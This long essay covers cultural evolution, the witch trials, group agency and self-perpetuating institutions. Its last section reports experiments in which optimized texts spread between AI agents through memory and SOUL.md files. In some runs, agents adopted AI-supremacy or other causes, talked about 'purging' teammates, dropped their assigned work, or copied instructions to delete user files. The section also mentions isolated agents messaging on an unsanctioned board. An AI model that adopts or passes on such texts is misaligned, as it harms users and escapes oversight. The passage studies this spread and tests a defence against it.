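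Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book helped found what some researchers call the standard model of cultural evolution, also accept that some cultural variants spread at the expense of others. But they don't think this requires discrete units like genes. Suppose a young man asks five people how many drinks a week are acceptable, hears 0, 0, 2, 7 and 11, and settles on the average, 4, which none of them said. If abstainers attract more listeners than drinkers do, the average in his town will still fall, and the fall will count as selection under Price's equation. Nettle's singers learn in much the same way.

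This objection counts more against treating memes as units than against the possibility that worried Dawkins. According to Hofhuis and Boudry, Richerson and Boyd themselves mention witch trials as a practice that spread even though it harmed the people who adopted it.

The remaining complaint is that memetics merely renames familiar psychology. People repeat a frightening rumour because it frightened them, and calling the rumour a meme that is good at causing fear adds nothing to that explanation. In a companion paper, Boudry and Hofhuis formulate this complaint as a challenge from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, which is to show how an item of culture could acquire purposes that conflict with those of the people who use it. They say that talk of memes will be "vacuous or superfluous" unless somebody meets the challenge. They claim only that it is useful to treat certain systems of false belief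 as selfish agents, and they reject the view that all culture consists of such agents.

### The witch trials

The main example is the persecution of witches in Europe, which killed tens of thousands of people between about 1430 and 1750. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but a new set of ideas about witches came together in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. According to these ideas, witches had made a pact with the Devil, met at night gatherings called sabbats, and could fly to distant ones. Because witchcraft was considered secret and exceptionally dangerous, courts could set aside the usual limits on torture.

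Each of these beliefs made it easier for one trial to lead to another. Torture produced confessions. People believed that witches gathered at sabbats, so they assumed that anyone who confessed had seen other witches and could name them. They also believed that witches could fly, so the people named might live in another town.

Hofhuis and Boudry explain why most specialists have abandoned general theories that witch hunts served a hidden purpose or relieved tensions within the community. The system worked so well that scholars long suspected somebody had designed it. They proposed that priests used it against religious rivals, the rich used it to distract the poor, men used it to keep women in their place, or officials wanted the victims' money. The surviving documents show that people were frightened of witches, and they reveal no secret plan. Most victims were women, but about a quarter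 were men, and women often made the accusations. Persecutors rarely got the property of those they executed, and trials were expensive. A large hunt usually left a community more divided than before.

Hofhuis and Boudry propose that selection explains why beliefs about witches seem designed. The beliefs varied from place to place, and some happened to produce larger hunts. Those hunts attracted more attention, and people elsewhere then adopted the beliefs behind them.

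The hunts in and around Trier, a Catholic city in western Germany, illustrate the process. Around 1590, after years of bad weather, rumours of witchcraft spread from the countryside into the city, and a boy described the people he said he had seen at a sabbat. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in Trier named 60. Hundreds of people died at the stake, among them Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. News sheets and sermons spread the story across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a manual that became a standard reference. Features that had been exceptional in Trier, such as reports of huge sabbats and the reliance on children as witnesses, became normal in later hunts at Ellwangen, Bamberg and Würzburg.

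People in the province of Holland, by contrast, tended to imagine the sabbat, if they thought of it at all, as a modest local dance with a few witches. Hunts there rarely went beyond a handful of executions, so people in other regions had little to report or imitate.

Some people deliberately promoted witch-hunting, most famously Heinrich Kramer, a friar who published a manual called *The Hammer of Witches* in 1487. Hofhuis and Boudry point out that Kramer barely mentions the sabbat, which was probably the most useful idea for multiplying trials, and that a long lull followed the book. They infer that he didn't understand what made hunts spread. This evidence is suggestive, but printers brought out thirteen more editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620, when large hunts were becoming common. Kramer's deliberate advocacy may therefore have contributed a good deal to the hunts.

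Hofhuis and Boudry also consider two other evolutionary explanations. One is that witch-hunting spread because it helped communities outcompete others. They reject this because the hunts did so much damage, and rose and fell too quickly for selection among communities to have had much effect. The other is drift, which they reject because the beliefs were too well adapted for chance to explain them.

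Hofhuis and Boudry's argument against drift does not rule out Sperber's alternative. Nettle's simulations produce the appearance of design without any selection, because learners keep changing what they learn in the same direction. The idea of the sabbat could have developed in a similar way. Nettle describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas in which people chose to read the more disgusting stories and made stories more disgusting when they retold them. Frightened people might invent, remember and exaggerate a night-time orgy with cannibalism whether or not it led to more trials. Separating the two explanations would require counting how often each version of the belief led to its adoption elsewhere, and measuring how much people changed it on the way. Hofhuis and Boudry offer well-chosen cases but no such count. Holland is their best comparison, but it differed from Trier in many ways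 besides its idea of the sabbat.

The philosopher Mary Midgley had already used the witch trials to argue against memetics, which she thought explained nothing about them. She held that understanding the trials meant looking at what people feared and intended. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that one has to start there. But while fear explains why a magistrate in Trier signed a warrant, it doesn't so easily explain why the beliefs of 1590 were much better at producing new suspects than those of 1480, when people also feared witches. The theory can help explain that difference. Many historians doubt that any general theory can cover events that varied so much from town to town. A writer for Nautilus found the idea fascinating but remained sceptical.

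### When is it fair to speak of aims?

Even if Hofhuis and Boudry are right that belief in the sabbat became common because it led to more trials, that alone wouldn't show that the belief aimed at more trials.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has studied the same step in biology, where people often say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, such language can be justified when it describes a product of natural selection, like the cactus, but it tends to cause confusion when applied to natural selection itself, as if evolution were trying to achieve something. By analogy, one might reasonably ask what a doctrine's features are for, but it would be a mistake to say that European culture was trying to have witch-hunts.

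Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also distinguishes a function from a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Goals belong to whole organisms, and only to those with what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that their features evolved because they contribute to one overall end. In his example, an ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs to get into a sheep, but the ant gains nothing. Most of what the ant does still helps it survive and reproduce, so a biologist who assumes that all its behaviour serves that end will misunderstand the climbing.

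By this standard, the "copy me" clause has a function once selection has made it common, but it has no goal. The case for a goal is a little stronger for the beliefs about witches, because several of them worked together to produce more accusations. It is weaker for most political ideologies. Jansson notes that conservative leaders such as Margaret Thatcher voiced strong concern about climate change in the 1970s and 1980s, and suggests that the issue later became associated with the left partly because the remedies involved regulation and subsidies. An ideology that people assembled this way may reflect old alliances more than any single goal.

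Wilson thinks Okasha's condition is less decisive than it seems. A gene has unity of purpose only in the trivial sense that all it does is copy itself, and the same is true of a copying clause. People often have conflicting goals, yet we still consider them agents. If unity is a matter of degree, it can't determine exactly where we should stop talking about aims.

Okasha's later paper suggests another requirement. He doubts that everything biologists call goal-directed has much in common, but thinks the most promising candidate for a common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. The witch-hunters had such a state, but it represented a world without witches. Apart from promoters like Kramer, apparently nobody had the goal of spreading witch-hunts as widely as possible, and no part of the doctrine had to represent that goal. So an idea can have a function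 that none of its believers intend. Calling that function an aim is convenient shorthand, and Hofhuis and Boudry also use it that way.

The shorthand has its dangers. Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, accuses biologists who talk this way of "Darwinian paranoia". According to *Agential thinking*, Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor much of an argument. The paper holds that the risks deserve more study than they have had. In the case of the witch trials, scholars spent a century looking for people with a hidden agenda, and they could easily repeat the mistake by attributing a hidden agenda to the belief itself.

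### Ships and sailors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasts about AI, has suggested that memes may be to people as sailors are to ships. Knowing whether a ship has a large hold or many guns helps predict where it will go, but knowing whether its crew are merchants or pirates helps much more. On this view, the best way to predict what people will do is to find out which ideas they hold, and the best way to explain those ideas is to trace how they competed with others for a place in people's minds.

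Kokotajlo tentatively concluded that an AI system capable enough to take up complex ideas might have no stable goal of its own, because its goal would depend on which ideas it had most recently encountered. Tests during training would then give limited reassurance, since the system would encounter very different ideas once people were using it. He also thought that results from simpler systems, which can't hold such ideas, might not apply to more capable ones.

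The comparison makes ideas seem more capable than they are. Sailors can see a storm coming and change course, but an idea can't, and neither can a memory file. A reader objected on these grounds that memes shouldn't get the credit for what a highly capable mind does, because the mind has models of the world and of other people and a meme has none. It is also ordinary psychology that beliefs predict behaviour. But Kokotajlo's worry requires only that a capable mind can take on a new goal from something it reads, and researchers can test that directly with AI agents.

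### Testing an ideology

In the invented temperance town, a picket that closes a new pub restores sobriety, as Flint's definition requires. But the picket also brings in new members, so it doesn't show whether the movement is better at producing sobriety or at spreading itself. The difference would be easier to see if the town went completely dry. If the meetings then stopped, sobriety was probably the movement's aim. If they continued and the speakers turned to tobacco and dancing, the movement would be restoring itself, though perhaps only because its members enjoy the company.

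Witch-hunting generally failed this test in any one town. Trier had some smaller trials later but never again let a hunt get so far out of control. Across Germany, large hunts kept breaking out in new places until the 1630s, when they became milder and more people criticized the trials.

Copying is a harder test for temperance than the pickets might suggest. If believers have as many children as their neighbours, and one child in five gives up the belief, the share of believers falls from 33% to about 27% in a generation. To make up the loss, the movement must convert one in ten of the other families' children. What the children learn also matters. A child who hears "never touch a drop" and later teaches "don't overdo it" has kept the family's interest in drink but dropped the goal of abstinence.

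Whether a small change could redirect an ideology depends on which part changes. Many believers know the temperance doctrine by heart and would probably correct a misprint in one pamphlet. The beliefs about witches had weaker points, such as the sabbat, the gathering that witches supposedly attended. Without it, a suspect had no particular reason to know any other witches, and a hunt might have ended with the first few victims, as it usually did in Holland. Nobody could have removed the sabbat from thousands of books and heads, but a court could refuse to act on names obtained by torture. That would have stopped the chain of accusations wherever the court had authority, whatever people there believed.

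## Are institutions agents in their own right?

A court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think such cases help to show that some organisations are group agents, with their own beliefs and aims that can differ from their members'. If they are right, a company could literally want growth, and keep pursuing it, after everyone in the company had stopped caring about it.

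### Three judges

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who have to decide whether a defendant must pay for an injury. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the injury (P) and they had a duty of care towards the victim (Q).

| | P: caused the injury? | Q: duty of care? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
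| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant doesn't have to pay. If they vote separately on P and Q and apply the law to the results, the defendant has to pay, although two of the three judges think that is wrong. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, and Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

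The dilemma need not be rare. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, it arises in 6 of the 64 sets of votes, or about 9%. In a very large group the figure approaches 25%, because P and Q each get a majority in a quarter of cases, but only about a quarter of the members accept both, which is too few for a majority. Real judges don't form their views at random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

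A better voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of four demands. It must work whatever consistent views the members hold, always give the group a complete and consistent set of views, count every member equally, and settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question. A group could avoid contradictions by requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each of the three questions, but three judges would then have to be unanimous, which would leave many cases undecided. It could obey a dictator, but then the group's views would just be the dictator's. List and Pettit prefer to let a group's answers to some questions settle others, even against the members' votes.

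A group that votes separately on the conditions for a decision can reach one that no member supports. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are considering a pay cut to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree that the cut is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts the protection, another doubts the danger, and the third can't afford the cut. All three oppose the cut, but each condition has a majority of two to one, so the cut passes if they vote on the conditions.

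Pettit also points out that the conditions may come from decisions the group made years earlier. Suppose the board of the growth company once voted to grow by 10% every year, and later accepted that this requires a new factory whenever the existing ones are full. The factories are now full, and none of the present directors would choose to build another. The board will still build one if it sticks to its past decisions, even though some of the deciding votes came from people who are now dead. The directors could repeal one of the old decisions, but they would have to agree on which.

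### What makes a group an agent?

The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s that a corporation is an agent because of its internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who decides what, and rules for which decisions count as the corporation's own. Suppose one director votes for a merger because she owes the chairman a favour, and another because he hopes for a bigger office. If the vote follows the procedure and fits company policy, on French's account the company has merged for corporate reasons, whatever the directors' reasons were.

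*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The growth company has accounts and forecasts, a target of 10%, and employees who can cut prices. List therefore treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the "hardware" is social rather than electronic.

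List acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A group can't act unless some of its members do, and its views depend entirely on theirs, even if in a complicated way. If every employee of the growth company stayed at home, the company would stop at once. An AI system, by contrast, may need little or nothing from people once they have designed and started it.

List thinks group agency matters for deciding who is responsible when things go wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found the company careless at every level, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, along with anyone who ran it, authorised its actions or designed its structure. The founder who wrote the growth company's bonus formula would still be responsible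 forty years later, as a designer of its structure.

### Is it only shorthand?

According to List, economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If the best explanations of a group's behaviour have to refer to its beliefs and goals, that is a reason to think it has them, at least until a better explanation comes along. This is a reply to the many people who would say that only members act, and that "the company wants to grow" means only that its managers or shareholders want it to. List's argument does not extend to the pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, because the workers' own aims are enough to explain the strike.

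The argument is weakest in its claim that the explanations need the group. In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen argues that List and Pettit take too little account of members who vote strategically. Suppose the court decides by voting separately on causation and duty of care. Judge A thinks that the defendant caused the injury but had no duty of care, and so should not be held liable. If A votes honestly, A helps to make the defendant liable. If A falsely votes "no" on causation, the majority votes "no" and the defendant goes free. The court has then found that the defendant did not cause the injury, though two of its three judges think otherwise.

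An observer who treats the court as a rational agent would expect it to follow the evidence and would struggle to explain this finding, which is easy to explain for someone who knows what A wants. Moen concludes that treating a group as an agent works reliably only in ideal circumstances, though he accepts that it may still be right to hold some groups responsible.

List and Pettit have looked for ways to make members prefer to vote honestly, but no procedure can guarantee it. A more promising reply is that members often lack the information to vote strategically, or care about the reasons as well as the result. Judges who must publish their reasoning, for example, may not want to sign a finding they think is false. List also holds that power struggles among members don't count against group agency as long as we still need group agency to explain what the group does overall.

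Moen's objection explains well how the court reached its finding, but it is less useful for explaining what happens next. If later courts treat the finding as settled, it will shape their decisions after Judge A has retired and everyone has forgotten the trick. The court's record is then more useful for predicting those decisions than A's private beliefs. The same is true of the board and its factories. New members act on the record, and that matters more than whether we call it a belief of the group.

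### Organisations that outlive their purpose

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The foundation, known as the March of Dimes after its fundraising campaign, paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and organised a huge trial, which showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked. Polio then declined rapidly, but the foundation still had a staff, thousands of local chapters and an excellent method of raising money. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and it now works mainly on the health of mothers and babies.

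The foundation is a real counterpart to the temperance movement whose town has gone completely dry. The vaccine removed its original target, but the foundation continued with a new one, babies' health. This isn't necessarily a criticism, since the new cause was good and dismantling a working organisation would have been wasteful. David Sills, a sociologist who studied the volunteers just before the change, thought the organisation was well placed to take on a new goal.

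Goal displacement doesn't describe the March of Dimes very well, though the foundation is the standard example. Robert Merton used the term in 1940 for officials who come to treat following the rules as the purpose of their work. The March of Dimes had achieved its goal and looked for a new one, which sociologists also call goal succession. A better example of displacement is the Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for a pension of $200 a month for older Americans. After the government introduced Social Security, the movement lost most of its support, and the remaining clubs turned increasingly to social events and selling vitamins.

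The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept to its goal more faithfully than the March of Dimes did, but with less and less effect. After Prohibition ended in 1933, it went on asking Americans to give up alcohol entirely, and it lost members and influence. Someone who studied only the organisations that are still large would miss many like it, and might conclude that organisations nearly always put survival ahead of their purpose.

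### Trusts and self-executing contracts

A founder who doubts that successors will keep the goal can write it into a trust. Trustees must then use the money as the document directs, and courts can make them do so, whereas heirs under a simple will can use the money as they like.

In Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia, the instruction to let the money grow survived better than the aim of helping young craftsmen. Franklin, who died in 1790, left each city £1,000 to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each sum would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, which is correct if every loan is repaid (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131,500). The cities were then to spend most of the money on public works and lend out the rest for another century. The funds lasted for 200 years, and at the end Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.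 But the old system of apprenticeship had faded long before, few craftsmen applied for loans, and the managers had moved much of the money into other investments.

English and American law lets charitable trusts like these last forever. If the purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. Private trusts were traditionally subject to the rule against perpetuities, which required that it become certain who would get the property no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. In practice, this limited a dead person's control over property to about a century. England now allows new private trusts 125 years. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983, and other American states followed, partly to attract business. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states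 without the rule by 2003.

A trust still needs trustees, who may be slow or dishonest but can also show common sense. A smart contract, a program that moves money according to fixed rules, does not need them. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, described the vending machine as its primitive ancestor. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, a contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, but no person has to approve the result.

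In 2016, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. An attacker found that the program paid out money before reducing the recipient's balance, and took about $50 million by repeatedly requesting payment before the balance changed. The program ran exactly as written and had no way to detect a theft. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to an altered ledger that returned the money. The users had the aim of protecting the investors, and the code was a poor attempt to express it.

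Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes people's deposits to make them hard to trace. Its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020. When the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 for helping North Korean hackers launder money, the contracts kept working. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody could own or control contracts that nobody could change. The contracts persist extremely well, but they don't steer events, since they would do nothing to win back criminals who stopped using them.

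Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagined that, at its most extreme, such automation could make the economy resemble a strategy game, in which players mine resources to make weapons, then use them to conquer territory with more resources. The essay admits that this scenario is weird and probably goes too far. A fixed contract can't make plans, so it could not play such a game, but an AI agent that controlled the contract's money could.

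### Selection among firms

Competition might also give firms aims that their managers never had. The economist Armen Alchian made a version of this argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. The travellers who got far would all be on that road, and an observer might think they had planned well. Similarly, the firms that survive may behave as if they were maximising profit even if their managers were guessing.

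Suppose two kinds of firm start with equal shares of an industry's sales. Firms of one kind reinvest their profits and grow by 8% a year. The others pay their profits to their owners and grow by 3%. After 20 years, the firms that reinvest have 72% of the sales. The industry as a whole has shifted toward expansion, which could happen without anyone wanting it to. Some of the owners who reinvest may do so only because they dislike paying tax on dividends.

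Under Okasha's distinction between functions and goals, this gives reinvestment a function but not a goal. It becomes a goal if managers notice which firms are growing and write expansion into their budgets, but then the goal belongs to the managers rather than the firm. Selection is also less precise than the example suggests. The fastest-growing firms may be the ones that borrow too much and go bankrupt, and rivals find it hard to copy routines they can't see. Companies are also short-lived. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded American companies and found that about half disappear within roughly ten years, mostly through mergers, and that old companies are about as likely to disappear as young ones.

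Selection among whole societies might favour different features. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that groups do better when their institutions are stable enough for people to rely on and flexible enough to cope with change. Models by Hadfield and others suggest that "silly rules", whose content is arbitrary and has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, help to hold a group together. A rule about what to wear to dinner, for example, gives people frequent, low-stakes chances to see whether others still enforce rules. If so, an institution may keep a silly rule for a reason that none of its members could give. The models show that this can happen, but they don't estimate how many real rules survive for this reason. Selection among societies is also slow.

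### Corporations and superintelligence

Kuipers (2012) holds that corporations are artificial agents already sharing the planet with people, and that they deserve more attention than the very small risk of robots taking over. Kuipers made that estimate of the risk before language models could act as agents. Others go further and call corporations superintelligences. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts this only in a limited sense. Corporations come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

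Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out Yudkowsky's case against the comparison, which is mainly that adding people helps with some tasks much more than others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than to let its best player play. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their cleverest employee.

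Outsiders can often see a better way for a company to pursue its apparent goals. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* points out that if corporations pursued their goals as well as possible, anyone could buy the best nuclear plant humans can imagine with a well-written contract. Corporations think no faster than the people in them and do little to improve how they think. Few have set up internal markets where employees bet on forecasts, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers.

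Arbital also doubts that corporations are very determined to survive. An executive may avoid a profitable crime because the company would get most of the benefit while the executive went to prison. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object if its plans required killing them.

These are good reasons to expect a superintelligent AI to be much more dangerous than a corporation, but they don't show that corporations aren't agents. Arbital agrees that corporations can plan and deceive people, because their members can. Most of the argument also depends on those members being human. The forum essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. As companies hand more decisions to AI systems, they may become faster, and fewer people will be able to object.

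A company can also be several kinds of agent at once, depending on the model one uses. An economist might treat the growth company as a rational seller that responds to prices, a biologist might compare it to an organism that repairs itself, and a cognitive scientist might study how sales information moves through its departments. The company could look healthy to the economist but fragile to the biologist, who would notice that all its factories depend on one supplier. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that whether a system is an agent at all also depends on the frame one chooses. This somewhat softens the dispute between List and Moen. Treating the company as one agent may be the best way to predict next year's prices, while understanding a strange board decision may require knowing the directors.

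### Why institutions do better than texts

Unlike a text, the growth company can recover from disturbances by itself. But an organisation's goal can change as it recovers, as happened with the March of Dimes, so it is worth checking whether the original goal survived or only the organisation did.

Institutions also have an advantage in copying because they rarely depend on one copy. If a fifth of a company's staff leave every year, only about 11% of the original staff remain after ten years, yet each year four-fifths of the employees already know the routines and can correct newcomers. Suppose each handover preserves an instruction 95% of the time. If only one person learns it each time, the instruction has a 36% chance of surviving 20 handovers. If three people learn it each time and pass on the version that at least two of them remember, the chance rises to about 86%.

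Institutions vary greatly in how easily a small change can redirect them. Nobody can redirect a smart contract that cannot be edited, but a judge can redirect a charitable trust with a single order. A new owner can replace a board in a day, but may spend years trying to change the company's established practices. A less obvious way to redirect a group that reasons from agreed premises is to change one of those premises. Someone who persuades a board that a market is about to double in size may change a series of later decisions without arguing for any of them.

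Part of the advantage comes from counting an institution's readers as part of the institution but not counting a text's readers as part of the text. A fairer comparison would compare a company with a text plus whoever obeys it, such as SOUL.md and the agents that load it. Even then, the company may have an advantage, because the 86% figure assumes that the three people make mistakes independently, whereas three AI agents that run the same model and read the same file are likely to make the same mistakes.

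## Can instructions in prompts and memory files spread from one AI agent to another?

A text that persuades one AI agent may well persuade others that run the same model. Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the AI agents that adopt it to pass it on. In August 2026 they published experiments on this kind of spread. The chain in which agents passed on a cryptocurrency advertisement showed that it is possible, and their other experiments show how often it happens, in which models, and how much of the message remains at the end.

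### A team of programmers

In the first set-up, six agents shared a simulated programming project. Five of them took tasks from a queue, wrote code and kept private memory files. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it a cause and urged it to win the others over. The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, the global dominance of one country (China, America or Germany) and AI supremacy over humans. At the end, the five programmers received an automated warning that they were about to lose their context, and had one last turn to write down what was important to them.

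A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. To score 3, an agent had to adopt the cause itself, for instance by designing software to help whales. An agent that merely retold a story about whales scored 1.

The researchers repeatedly selected the versions of each prompt that spread best, usually over nine rounds, with another model, Kimi K2.5, writing the variants. They targeted two small, fast models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the harmful causes, they used only Gemini because every attempt on Haiku failed. The results therefore show what a text can do after extensive optimization, mostly against the models it was optimized on.

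Benign causes spread in every model, except that DeepSeek V3.2 didn't record the AI welfare cause, apparently because it was bad at using its memory file. The AI supremacy cause spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Some teams abandoned their work altogether. A team of Haiku agents started writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email. Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. They rarely did anything more dangerous, and started sending commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

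Much of this spread came from the infected agent repeatedly promoting the cause itself. When it could message only one teammate, who could message everyone else, the cause usually did not spread beyond that teammate.

### What survives a chain of strangers

A chain tests whether a text can keep spreading without the agent that first promoted it. Each newly infected agent loses its conversation history before it meets the next agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues call each of these transfers a hop.

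For the ideologies, the researchers measured spread and content separately. An agent went on to the next hop if its files contained anything likely to make it pass a message on, even if the message had changed. The researchers then asked it questions meant to bring out the ideology without naming it. In one, they asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. An agent that had absorbed the AI welfare text replied that it wasn't the right one to advise.

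The texts from the programming team did badly. Two of them, on AI supremacy and German dominance, infected no new agents, and the whale text rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but the agents' answers contained little of the ideology, and less as the chain went on.

The researchers then bred new texts in two-hop chains and scored them on both how well they spread and how much of their ideology survived. A few kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. Many others scored well over two hops but later lost their ideology, yet continued to infect new agents about as often as before. In one chain that began with a text about AI supremacy, a late agent described its main duty as keeping the protocol going until humans gave it a task, and was considering writing some monitoring scripts in the meantime. In another chain, a call for AI rights lost its position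 on rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind and asking it to do the same.

Anyone who counted only infected agents would have thought these attacks were going well, but their author would have had reason to be disappointed.

The message changed partly because each new agent already had OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md, which covers things like being resourceful and careful with a user's data, and the ideology blended into it. Agents also retold the message in their own words, usually in a form that other agents would find easier to accept. Because these changes weren't random, they are closer to the reconstruction that Sperber describes in people than to drift, and they belong in the last term of Price's equation.

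The ideology lasted best when agents copied at least part of the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare such texts to quines, computer programs that output only their own code. Exact copying avoids paraphrasing, but agents have to agree to do it. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant and tended to keep the text in separate files.

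### Two contacts or six

Where an agent keeps the text matters a great deal. The evidence comes from four texts that asked for an action rather than a belief, ranging from creating the cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's personal files. All four spread among agents running Haiku or Gemini, at a rate that hardly changed from hop to hop, mostly because the agents copied them exactly.

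About 88% of infected agents had the text in SOUL.md, which is included in their system prompt. The rest had it only in an ordinary file.

| Where the agent kept the text | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver | Contacts needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% | about 2 |
| An ordinary file | 17% | 68% | 14% | about 6 |

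Most of the gap comes from the sender. Agents with the text in an ordinary file often overlooked it or decided to ignore it, and never mentioned it. When they tried to pass it on, they succeeded slightly more than half the time, compared with about 71% for agents that had it in SOUL.md. The agents chose where to save the text, and those that chose an ordinary file may also have toned it down, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

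The last column follows from p, the probability that an infected agent infects another agent it meets. An infected agent that meets k others infects k × p of them on average, so the number of new infections grows only if k is more than 1/p. That threshold is about 1.8 for SOUL.md (1/0.55) and about 5.9 for an ordinary file (1/0.17). If every agent meets three others, a hundred agents with the text in SOUL.md would infect 165 more, which would infect another 272. A hundred agents with it in ordinary files would infect 51, which would infect 26, and the outbreak would soon die out.

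These figures apply at the start of an outbreak, if every agent is susceptible. If half the agents run a model that always refuses, p is halved and the threshold for SOUL.md rises from two contacts to four. A developer also cannot be sure how many contacts an agent has. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on the company Hugging Face and found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

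A long chain is also weak evidence that a text would exceed the threshold in a real network. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at each hop, however few agents were still infected. With 20 meetings per hop, a text that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of reaching the next hop. In a real network, each infected agent would need more than ten contacts on average for the number of infections to grow.

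### When nobody picks the winners

In the earlier tests, the researchers chose which versions of a text to keep. In a further test, they ran the four action texts through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop, and let the agents' own changes accumulate. They deleted all files except SOUL.md between sessions, so a text could survive only in that file.

All four texts were still spreading at the end. Two had hardly changed, because altered versions kept dying out. The other two had changed considerably, and when the researchers tested each version in 50 meetings, some of the new ones infected more agents than the originals did. Oddly, some of the surviving versions included permission for later agents to rewrite or abandon the text.

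This looks like natural selection among texts, with nobody choosing which ones spread, but the evidence is weak. An infection rate near 50% measured over 50 meetings has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, and when several versions are compared, the highest measured rate will usually overstate that version's true rate.

Selection probably doesn't explain why almost all the successful texts (99%) dwelt on consciousness or persistence, because 96% of the texts that Kimi K2.5 wrote before any selection did too. Some of this came from the researchers' instructions, since the figure fell to 53% when they removed most of the hints about persistence. The rest seems to be a common tendency of language models. Five of the six models the researchers asked to write such texts produced much the same themes, and only Llama 3.3 largely avoided them.

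### Which agents refuse

More capable models were not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every action text, even when the researchers gave it an empty SOUL.md and bred texts specifically against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the programming team, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

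Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. Giving them work helped, mainly because an infected agent would resume its unfinished project without telling anyone about the text. A strong personality did not protect them. One agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted the whole text and promised, in character, to pass it on. Agents were much warier when they believed a message came from a social network.

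The most effective defence was a single paragraph in SOUL.md telling agents that self-spreading ideas existed and that they should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning in place, the action texts stopped spreading completely. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to try to breed texts that could get past the warning, but gave up after 15 rounds and more than 150 texts, none of which got beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own files.

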